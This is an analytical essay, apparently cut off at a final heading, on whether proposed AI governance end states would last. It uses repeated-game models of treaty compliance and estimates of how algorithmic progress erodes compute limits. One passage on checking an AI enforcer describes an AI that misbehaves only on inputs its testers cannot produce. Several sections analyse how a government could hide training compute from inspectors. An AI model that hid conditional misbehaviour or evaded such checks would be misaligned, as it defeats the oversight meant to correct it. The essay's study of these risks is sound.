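# Do AI endgames last? How each proposed end state holds or decays

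## The proposed end states, and what it means for one to decay

An AI endgame, or end state, is a lasting arrangement proposed as the goal of the transition to advanced AI. Examples include a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems and a single agency with the sole right to build them. Writers on AI governance have argued a good deal about which end states are desirable and how to reach them, but less about whether they would last.

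Suppose the United States, China and nearly every other state agree to stop training AI systems beyond a fixed size. Inspectors sit in the large data centres, the ban works, and for a decade the risk of an AI catastrophe is close to zero. Then the people who negotiated the ban retire, and a budget committee cuts funding for inspections. Scientists in one country find useful work just outside the inspectors' remit. A second government suspects they are doing more than it can prove, so it quietly starts its own programme as insurance, and a third government copies the second. Thirty years after the signing, three countries are running the training that the treaty forbids. No one has repealed the treaty or chosen this result, and each government could reasonably justify its own part in it.

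### What an end state has to achieve

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for AI risk, has estimated how long an end state such as the ban would need to hold. The estimate comes from its work on "theories of victory", a phrase from military strategy for an end state paired with a believable account of how to reach it. The end state has to meet two criteria. The first is existential security, which means that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future with care. Convergence Analysis takes this to mean an expected time to failure of roughly several hundreds or thousands of years. The second criterion is preserved optionality, which means that humanity can still choose a different future later.

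Convergence Analysis considers the objection that the security standard is excessive, since regulators ordinarily accept that some danger always remains and keep working to hold it down, but rejects it for existential risks. Humanity can't recover from extinction the way a city recovers from a flood, so any constant yearly risk makes extinction almost certain eventually, and a smaller one only delays it. If the yearly risk were one in a thousand (an invented figure), humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five thousand.

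That argument holds only if the yearly risk stays roughly constant. If the same one-in-a-thousand risk halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2 per cent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes how such a decline could happen. A dominant institution might at first secure only enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to make itself stable for a few hundred years, and so on.

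Convergence Analysis's figure also falls short of the standard set by its own argument, if the argument is read strictly. An end state with an expected life of 300 years and a constant yearly risk has about a one in ten chance of failing within its first thirty years, and it almost certainly fails eventually. The figure makes sense only as an interpretation of "long enough to plan", and Convergence Analysis does not derive it from anything, so it seems best to treat it as an order of magnitude. Losing an end state is also a different event from the catastrophe. If an end state fails within thirty years, nobody has died yet, but people no longer have reason to expect that nobody will.

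Optionality is a separate criterion from security because a secure future can still be terrible. A global dictatorship, for example, might keep the risk of extinction near zero for ten thousand years. More generally, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and distributions of power can become fixed without an existential catastrophe, with large effects on the long-term future. Convergence Analysis wants to rule out even a mediocre permanent future, and hopes for a period of "long reflection" in which people work out what relationship with AI they want.

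The two criteria are in tension, because an arrangement that anyone can easily change is open but will not protect anybody for long. Forethought, a research institute concerned with the transition to superintelligence, faces the same tension in describing a good interim society, which it calls "viatopia". It says such a society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, but its structures should be stable enough that they "cannot be easily overturned".

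### Five proposals

A *moratorium* is an enforced ban on developing AI beyond a stated threshold. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have both argued for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training) and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. The ban would last until development can proceed safely, potentially for decades.

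In a *balance of power*, several actors hold advanced AI and none can overpower the rest. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a form called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power deters the others by threatening to sabotage any AI project that endangers it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, analyses a similar scenario called "Threat of Sabotage" and lists "ambiguous stability" among its drawbacks. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a longer-lasting version, in which no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together) until at least the end of the century.

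A *defence-dominant world* is one where protecting against attack stays cheaper and more effective than attacking. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for working toward it through "defensive acceleration", which builds on Nick Bostrom's older idea that societies should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Such a world is appealing because it puts no technology permanently off limits. MIRI's team is pessimistic about it because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

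Under a *monopoly*, only one human-controlled body has the most advanced AI, and it stops others from building it. Bertrand Russell suggested a similar strategy for nuclear weapons shortly after Hiroshima, in which the United States would use its temporary lead to impose disarmament on everyone outside its alliance, by war if necessary. In the AI version, the US government races to superintelligence and uses its advantage to shut down rival projects. MIRI's team calls this strategy the "US National Project" and considers it extremely dangerous. The team bases its account on stories by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

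A *sovereign AI* holds final authority and acts on its own values, and no human can overrule it. (Governments also use the phrase in an unrelated sense, for home-grown AI capacity.) Few people advocate one outright. Finnveden and his co-authors come close to describing one when they imagine rival powers designing AI systems to embody a compromise between their interests, then giving those systems the military means to enforce it. The attraction is that no party could later back out. They claim that such an arrangement may be feasible, but mostly don't address whether anybody should build it.

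The list leaves out today's world, in which private companies race under light regulation, because MIRI's team says it has seen no credible account of how that situation could remain stable in the long run. The team expects governments to want more control as AI becomes militarily important.

### Two meanings of "leviathan"

Much of the literature treats the monopoly and the sovereign AI as a single proposal, the "AI leviathan". Convergence Analysis defines it as a single well-controlled AI system or an AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce existential security, although the two are very different.

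The confusion goes back to the sources, which use "Leviathan" in different senses. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reasoned that an agency able to enforce treaties between rival powers on their vital interests would in effect have to be a "global superintelligent Leviathan". Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), used the word in a warning that liberal democracy is precariously balanced between an all-seeing global surveillance regime and the collapse of the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes both a "despotic Leviathan", a state that AI has made too strong for its citizens, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost legitimacy to private actors with powerful AI.

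The leviathan's durability depends on whether any human can overrule it. If humans can, the weak point is whoever holds the controls. Convergence Analysis concedes that human control over the leviathan would give malicious or unwise people something to exploit. The worry here is capture, in which a person or group takes over an institution and turns it to their own ends. If no human can overrule it, there is nobody at the controls to bribe or depose, but also nobody to correct a mistake in its construction. The worry then becomes value drift, an unintended change over time in the goals it acts on.

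Hammond has suggested a "bounded leviathan" that stays under human control, perhaps with weaker enforcement as a result. This would be a monopoly. But if an agency's human board signs whatever its AI recommends, and could no longer stop the AI by refusing, the agency is a sovereign AI, even though humans are still nominally in charge.

### What counts as decay

An end state decays when it turns into a different arrangement without anyone choosing the result. The sequence of steps is its decay path. In the thirty-year case, for example, retirement, cost-cutting and suspicion turned a moratorium into an arms race.

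Most published doubts about end states concern how hard they are to reach rather than whether they would last. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Nearly all the obstacles that MIRI's team lists for the US National Project, such as keeping the lead and avoiding war, come before the monopoly is in place. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project attempts a unipolar outcome (one nation in control) and a one-third chance that it attempts a multipolar one. It gives the unipolar attempt a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and the multipolar attempt a three-in-four chance. Together, these estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance of a unipolar world, 25 per cent of a multipolar one and 58 per cent of catastrophe.

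These are one person's guesses at how likely each outcome is to come about. He calls the outcomes stable and doesn't estimate the chance of losing one later, though he warns that one-nation rule could turn into lasting authoritarianism. The difficulty of reaching an end state is a poor guide to how long it would last. A pause by the United States alone would need far fewer signatures than a world treaty, but Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

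Decay also differs from endorsed change, which is change made through procedures that the end state was meant to keep open. If researchers learn to build superintelligence safely and the treaty's members then vote to lift the moratorium, the moratorium has ended without decaying. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution might aim to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

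This distinction is not always clear. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues lets the parties revise the training limits after it takes effect. Suppose its council raises the limit five times in twenty years, each time because inspectors can no longer enforce the old one. Every vote follows the rules, but the members are only formalizing losses that have already happened, and they never vote on the total increase. This is better classed as decay, because a vote can endorse a change only if the voters could have kept things as they were.

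An end state can also persist after its purpose is gone. If the moratorium holds perfectly and researchers find a safe way forward, the ban could still stay for another eighty years because its council cannot agree on how to lift it. The ban would not have decayed, but it would now only withhold benefits and close off futures. An arrangement can likewise survive intact while a danger it never covered, such as an engineered pandemic, ends the world it was protecting.

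An end state counts as lasting only while it works in practice. In the thirty-year case, the treaty is still in force, but the ban no longer works. To tell whether an end state has decayed, we have to know what it was supposed to do, and proposals can be vague about that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors might check the research ban in the MIRI treaty, leaves open where the boundary of forbidden research should lie. Until someone draws that boundary, nobody can say when the ban stopped working.

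### Lock-in

The problem with the eighty-year ban is too much stability, which is usually called lock-in. Finnveden and his co-authors define a feature of the world as becoming locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating things like the weather as random. Human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition, and so is the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently infeasible.

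The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently in *The Precipice* (2020), as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this definition requires specifying who might make the change and what options they have. Suppose a sovereign AI has the technical means to rewrite its own goals at any time, but its designers made it averse to doing so. On one reading of Ord's definition, nothing is locked in, because the AI could change its goals. On the probability definition, the goals are locked in if the informed observer would bet heavily that they will stay the same.

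Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that the newer definition cannot distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions forever from a thoughtful society that has considered its values at length and remains willing to reconsider them, but is unlikely to change its mind. Anyone who cares about optionality will want to tell these apart, so they will also need to check whether an end state's procedures for endorsed change still work.

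Lock-in also affects where decay leads. Finnveden and his co-authors observe that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a highly stable condition, it should be expected to enter one over a long enough period. The same reasoning applies to yearly extinction risk, and it holds whether the stable condition is good or bad. A moratorium might lapse into racing and be restored after a scare. If it lapses into extinction, or into a tyranny that can suppress every rival, there is no recovery, because these are close to absorbing states, which the world never leaves once it enters them. An end state that depends on constant upkeep must therefore be maintained successfully every year, so it matters whether those able to break it would lose by trying. The theory of repeated games can help show whether they would.

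## How to test whether an end state enforces itself

An end state enforces itself if those able to break it would lose by trying. For example, drivers keep to their side of the road even where there are no police, because crossing over risks a head-on collision. But they keep to the speed limit mostly where they expect a patrol. Both rules might last fifty years in a country with traffic police, but only the first would survive if the policing stopped.

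Six questions help show which kind of rule an end state resembles. Their order matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What holds the end state in place?
2. Who would gain by breaking it?
3. Would others see a breach and reverse it before it pays?
4. Does a disturbance shrink or grow?
5. Who checks the enforcer?
6. Does upkeep get cheaper or dearer with time?

### What holds it in place, and who would gain by breaking it

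An end state may depend on its members' interests, an enforcer's power, a physical fact (such as attack being harder than defence), or the way someone has built an AI. One way to test whether it enforces itself is to imagine that every inspector, auditor and guard stops work for a year. The arrangement enforces itself if it would look much the same at the end of that year, but not if several governments would have restarted forbidden training.

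The list of those who would gain by breaking the end state should include people inside the institutions as well as states and companies. A minister might gain from breaking a treaty that serves the country well, because he could announce the results before an election. The list should also include people who gain by neglecting upkeep. In the example of the thirty-year moratorium, the budget committee cut inspections only to save money.

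### How patient the parties have to be

The theory of repeated games studies parties that interact repeatedly and face the same choice each time. Suppose two governments agree to limit AI training, and each decides every year whether to comply. While both comply, each receives a reward R per year. A government that cheats while the other complies receives a larger amount, the temptation T. Once the other government finds out, it stops complying too, and from then on each receives the punishment payoff P, which is lower than R. A government that complies while the other cheats receives even less than P.

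Both governments care less about next year than about this one. A payoff next year is worth d times the same payoff now, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The discount reflects impatience and the chance that the person deciding will have left office by then.

Complying for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If the other government discovers a breach after one year, cheating is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

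R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d),

which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For example, if T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so a government complies if it values next year at least half as much as this year. Most governments would probably meet that condition.

The bar rises if cheating stays hidden. A government that escapes notice for k years collects T for all of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

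dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs, d must still be at least 0.5 when k is 1, but this minimum rises to about 0.87 when k is 5 and 0.93 when k is 10. A leader who discounts each year by a tenth and has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing office has a d of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. She complies if inspectors would catch her within three years, but cheats if they would take four.

More capable AI could also make cheating more valuable. If T rises from 5 to 9 and the other payoffs stay the same, the required d rises to 0.75 for a breach discovered after one year and to about 0.94 for one discovered after five. An agreement can therefore stop enforcing itself even if the inspectors and governments don't change.

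Meeting the condition means only that compliance can last if everyone expects it to. Racing is also stable in this model, because a government that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too, however patient it is. The formula shows whether two governments that trust each other would keep complying despite the temptation to cheat, but not how they could rebuild that trust after losing it.

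### When the punishment never comes

Now suppose a successful breach wins a decisive strategic advantage, so the victim can no longer retaliate and the cheat collects T every year for good. Cheating is then worth T/(1 − d) and complying R/(1 − d). Since T is larger than R, cheating is worth more at every value of d. This is the formula for hidden breaches with k infinite, which makes dᵏ zero for any d below 1. Patience usually supports an agreement, but here it makes matters worse, because a patient government cares more about a permanent prize.

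Even an uncertain prize can be enough. Let p be the chance that a breach wins the decisive advantage after a year, with discovery and the usual punishment if it fails. The condition becomes

d ≥ (T − R)/((1 − p)(T − P)).

With the original payoffs, a one-in-four chance of success raises the required d from 0.5 to about 0.67. At a one-in-two chance, no d below 1 is high enough.

A harsher punishment can deter the gamble. If failure meant devastating retaliation, say P = −15, a government facing even odds would need a d of only 0.2 to comply. But the threat works only if the victim would carry it out, and it can't deter a breach that is certain to succeed. A rival that sees a decisive advantage coming also has a reason to attack first.

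The test for an end state is therefore whether discovery and response together take less time than the breach needs to become irreversible. If a secret project needs three years to win a decisive lead, inspectors who find it after two have done their job. But the agreement still fails if their governments then need another two years to agree on sanctions.

### Whether a disturbance shrinks or grows

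The two governments in this model never forgive, which makes their threat strong but also means the agreement cannot recover from a mistake. If inspectors raised a false alarm in one year out of twenty (an invented rate), the agreement would last about twenty years on average, even if nobody ever cheated.

They could instead retaliate for two years and then resume complying. With the original payoffs and discovery after one year, this works if d + d² is at least 1, so d must be at least about 0.62 rather than 0.5. The parties need to be a little more patient under this milder threat, but the agreement can recover.

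With many parties, a useful test is how many further breaches each breach provokes on average. If the average is one half, a single breach leads to about two in total, including the first, and then the breaches stop. If the average is one and a half, breaches tend to spread until no parties are left to join in. The thirty-year moratorium unravelled in this way. Punishment can lower the average, and so can quick, public proof that a suspected breach did not happen.

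### Who checks the enforcer, and what upkeep costs

An enforcer strong enough to reverse any breach is often strong enough to commit one itself. If nobody can retaliate against it, only its own goals restrain it, as with a government that has a decisive advantage.

Human institutions deal with this by having officials watch one another, although the officials all have their own desires. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution run by AI might do better. AI systems that had learned more on the job would work under copies that had learned less, and those copies would have to approve each new design. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill adds that an institution could reload the original AI to check its successors. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution instead of relying on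 the Supreme Court.

Finnveden and his co-authors point out that these checks could miss an AI that behaves badly only when it sees an input its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They suggest supervising the AI more closely whenever such an input appears, and using tools to inspect its internal computations. Even if all this kept an enforcer's values fixed, it would protect the rest of the world only if those values were good.

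Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that much of the cost of stability may be fixed, such as the cost of setting up central enforcement of treaties or reorganising governments so that they can vet essential AI systems. Once a society has paid these fixed costs, it might become several orders of magnitude more stable at little extra cost, though they allow that other costs could rise.

Surveillance is an example of how much costs can change. By one estimate, renting computing hardware at least roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Using that much hardware to watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost around $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the same source reports that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a 100-fold fall,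 the cost would be about $880 per person a year. These figures assume that an AI able to do the watching exists and needs no more computation than a brain.

Cheaper computation also makes forbidden AI cheaper to build, so the test should compare the enforcer's costs with the cheater's. MacAskill calls the favourable case, in which each stable period makes possible a longer one, "lock-in escape velocity". In the unfavourable case, each decade of enforcement costs more than the last, until the enforcer can no longer afford to maintain the end state.

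### Why past regimes did not last

Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to be permanent, but none has succeeded so far. *AGI and Lock-in* gives four of the reasons: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a report from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has a similar list for totalitarian states, which typically fell to war, resistance or failed succession plans. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that past instability is weak evidence about the future if AI can remove its causes.

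Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without fighting it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government then rearmed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. AI alone would not remove foreign influence. Removing it would take a world government or something close to one, and Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

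New technology has disrupted both values and military power. Agriculture led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such disruptions would stop at technological maturity, the point at which all major technologies exist. They might stop mattering sooner if one coalition already dominated the world and could produce as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, because a new invention would then be unlikely to help a powerless faction overtake it.

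Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. An institution that automated its army and essential services would not depend on such people, and with a large enough advantage in power it could also defeat a revolt without inside help. This assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals intended for them. Finnveden and his co-authors think that solving a relatively easy version would be enough. The AI would only need to be about as capable as a human, and a dominant institution could spend heavily on testing because it could ban faster, less reliable competitors. Their main uncertainty about outside threats is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

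Ageing is the cause that technology could remove most directly, through medicine or by giving power to AI systems that don't age. Researchers disagree about how much difference that would make. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In a summary of his work on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao died. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, he puts the chance that an immortal Stalin would still rule Russia at 80 per cent.

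Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. He fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders and found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. A participant in the online discussion of *Against immortality* replied that the average dictator is the wrong one to worry about. If 2 per cent of dictators could hold on for a thousand years, the historical data would probably be too thin to show it. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. The explanations he considers include longer lives and dictators becoming better at keeping power.

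Caplan and Sandberg could both be largely right, because the effect of removing one cause of failure depends on which others remain. Suppose that each year a dictator still in power has a 2 per cent chance of losing it to each of the four causes. (These figures are invented to land near Sandberg's result.) His total chance of falling each year is about 8 per cent, so he can expect to rule for about twelve and a half years. Without ageing, the chance drops to 6 per cent and the expected reign rises to about seventeen years, a gain of roughly four. But if the other three causes have already gone, ending ageing extends his expected reign from fifty years to for ever. Sandberg's estimate applies to a world that still has coups and invasions, and is of little use for predicting how long a dictator would last without them.

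Apart from the end of ageing, these changes mostly require an institution that already dominates the world. They give much more reason to expect a monopoly or a sovereign AI to last than a moratorium or a balance of power, in which several governments keep their own armies.

### Does competition prevent lock-in?

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky considered societies of digital people, such as minds copied from human brains into software. Whoever controlled the computers could program a virtual world to reset itself if, for example, its rulers were about to lose power. Karnofsky thought such a society might stay the same for billions of years.

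In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that this ignores cost. In a competitive world, digital people would do nearly all the useful work. Resetting them to copies from generations ago would replace skilled workers with people who only knew how to work in a vanished economy. Spying and censorship cost money too, so a regime that paid for them would lose ground to rivals that didn't. Hanson thinks this has already happened to many totalitarian governments. He grants two exceptions, a world government with no outside competitors and a place where defence is far cheaper than attack, and says he worries about both.

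Karnofsky replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that a society may be able to lock some things in without becoming much less competitive. Modern states have differed greatly in ideology and respect for human rights while still competing economically and militarily. A reset could also restore people's loyalties while keeping the results of their research. And several moderate factors, such as some advantage for defenders and a small number of coordinating powers, might together make lock-in possible even if none could alone. Hanson answered that Karnofsky still had to show why either exception was likely, and that digital life had little to do with it.

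Karnofsky conceded part of this in *Weak point in “most important century”*, where he called his main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and one of the less developed parts of his argument. He accepted that technology could reduce ageing, disorder and natural disasters much more easily than competition between societies. He suggested that competition might still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers divided up space by agreement, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. He also noted that endless competition might have a predictable result, a galaxy full of beings that do little except strive for resources.

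In his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argued that immortality does not guarantee stable values, since firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders and still change a great deal. He also warned that a central power strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values might itself cause lock-in. MacAskill has since argued that past upheaval need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles. He thinks AI-enforced treaties between rival countries could last too, provided each side could verify that all of the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty.

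Hanson seems right that competition is decisive, but how much enforcement slows growth also matters. If enforcement reduced a society's growth by one percentage point a year (another invented figure), a rival that started level would be about 2.7 times as large after a century. If it reduced growth by a tenth of a point, the rival would be only about 10 per cent larger. A restriction with such a small effect might survive for a long time among competitors. A ban on the most powerful technology available would probably slow growth by more than that in a country that keeps the ban while others don't.

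### A checklist for any end state

An end state enforces itself if everyone able to break it would lose by doing so, disturbances to it shrink over time, and it survives when spending on enforcement stops. If it fails any of these tests, it depends on upkeep, and the failed tests show what that upkeep must address.

| Question | What to write down | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What holds it in place? | The mechanism, and what would change if enforcement stopped for a year | |
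| Who would gain by breaking it? | Every state, company, official or AI able to do so, with rough values of T, R, P and d for each | |
| Would others see a breach and reverse it before it pays? | Years until discovery (k), years until an effective response, years until the breach becomes irreversible, and the chance (p) that it wins a decisive strategic advantage | |
| Does a disturbance shrink or grow? | How often false alarms occur, how many further breaches each breach provokes, and the route back to compliance | |
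| Who checks the enforcer? | Who can overrule or replace it, and what it would lose by refusing to obey | |
| Does upkeep get cheaper or dearer? | The yearly cost now and in twenty years, for the enforcer, for a cheat, and for members compared with outsiders | |

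## A moratorium: how its limits wear away as algorithms improve

A moratorium would hold up badly if enforcement stopped for a year. Governments would soon suspect one another of restarting forbidden training, and some probably would have restarted it. How long a moratorium lasts therefore depends largely on whether enforcing it gets easier or harder. The limit on computation is the easiest part to measure, and it weakens every year that it is left unchanged.

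### What the ban has to control

Building an advanced AI system takes chips, a large training run, and research into how to train it. Chips are the easiest to control, because few factories make the best ones and a big cluster needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. Training runs are harder to control, because inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Research is harder still, because some of it needs only a whiteboard. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

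Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about inspection. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked under those conditions in the past. Their argument is plausible while such a project needs an enormous data centre, but less so if it can fit in a rented office.

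A moratorium limits computation as a stand-in for capability, because inspectors can count chips and hours but can't easily measure how dangerous an unfinished system will be. Its drafters choose an amount of computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), below which they think nobody could build a dangerous system with current methods. Better methods then reduce the computation needed to build such a system. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, then after five years a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP will permit systems that would have taken 243 times as much computation when the moratorium was signed.

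### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of how fast algorithms improve. It is based on a statistical model fitted to more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted text. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold fall each year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is about five to fourteen months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

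Later estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, then compared capability with training compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the range is 1x to 50x. Much of that uncertainty comes from how much capability a developer gains by adding compute, which they could estimate from only three families of Meta's models.

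MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that models from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level of capability. This minimum fell by a factor of 16 a year in the median trend and 60 in a weighted average. The author expects it to fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

These figures measure catch-up, or how much compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier partly because a small model can learn from a large one's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the original training compute. Because distillation requires an existing model to learn from, the catch-up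 rate probably overstates how fast a secret project would build a dangerous system if nobody had built one before the moratorium. If somebody had, a thief with a copy could reproduce it with little compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that algorithms could improve much more slowly under a ban. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and found that most saved little compute. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer behind modern language models, and this gain grew with the size of the training run. By their extrapolation, better algorithms had made the largest runs about 3,400 times as efficient by 2023, but had made runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP perhaps only 20 times as efficient. A 20-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.3x a year.

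### A thousand hidden chips

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and danger happens to begin exactly there with the methods known at the time. One government hides 1,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them working at 40 per cent of that speed. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the cluster performs

1,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

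or about an eighth of what it needs. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, the gap closes after ln 8 / ln g years. That is about two years at 3x and eight years at 1.3x.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Time to close the 8x gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, very small runs | 1.3x | none given | 8 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x | 2 years |
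| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 1x to 50x | 14 months |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x | 11 months |
| MIRI, forecast for the next year | 20x | 2x to 200x | 8 months |

The cluster would never exceed the limit. If the treaty restricted only the size of training runs, the government wouldn't have to hide the cluster.

A lower limit would help, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. The same cluster would exceed that limit within about a month, and only a cluster of fewer than about 80 chips could run for a year without doing so. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, this hundredfold margin would last about four years if algorithms improved 3x a year, and about eighteen years at 1.3x. But the drafters would have to guess where danger begins, and there would be no margin if their guess were a hundred times too high.

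### Would a permanent ban have to reach laptops?

A commenter on Convergence Analysis's essay about theories of victory argued that controlling data centres could never be enough for a permanent ban, because algorithms would keep improving until a home computer could do what once took a data centre. The authorities would then have to control or destroy every computer and smartphone, and stop anyone from making new ones outside their control. Another commenter replied that this follows only if progress continues far enough, and that physical limits or enforcement might stop it sooner. The first commenter agreed that progress can't continue for ever, but thought most experts would accept that a single laptop could in theory host a powerful model.

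How long a compute limit lasts depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. A laptop that sustained 10¹³ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year, about 300,000 times less than 10²⁶. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in about twelve years at 3x a year, or forty-eight at 1.3x. These rough estimates assume that the trend continues well beyond anything researchers have observed, and they ignore the laptop's limited memory.

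Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress, because if the most valuable ideas help only in large runs, researchers confined to small ones may not recognise them. But Epoch AI points out that their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and that they extrapolated the results by five orders of magnitude. The 1.3x figure also describes runs around a billion times smaller than the hidden cluster's. Capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI's author thinks better data is probably the reason. A ban on large runs would not stop people from improving data. It also would not stop them from using existing AI systems to look for better algorithms, unless inspectors watched that work too. For a moratorium that limits only training, 1.3x therefore seems an optimistic assumption.

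Members could also tighten the limits as algorithms improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the amount of compute under monitoring must either expand over time or start large. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the inspectors in the example would go from searching for clusters of 1,000 chips to searching for clusters of four within five years. At 1.3x a year, they would still be searching for clusters of about 270. Each reduction would also bring more ordinary users under the ban, such as hospitals and universities that had been training models legally, and some of them would lobby against further reductions.

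The remaining reply is that the ban need not be permanent. Scher and colleagues' treaty is temporary, and the objector in the comments thought that controlling data centres might be enough for ten or twenty years. But even a temporary ban depends on algorithmic progress slowing down. If algorithms improve 3x a year, then after ten years one of the chips in the example could do in seven weeks what originally took 10²⁶ FLOP. At 1.3x a year, the same job would still need nearly 600 chips running for a year.

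A temporary ban is weaker if everyone knows when it will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the final year, so each government has a reason to cheat then. That removes the reason to comply in the year before, and so on back to the start. A condition such as "until it is safe" avoids a fixed date, but governments would still want to prepare as they saw that the condition was close to being met.

### When pausing serves a state's own interest

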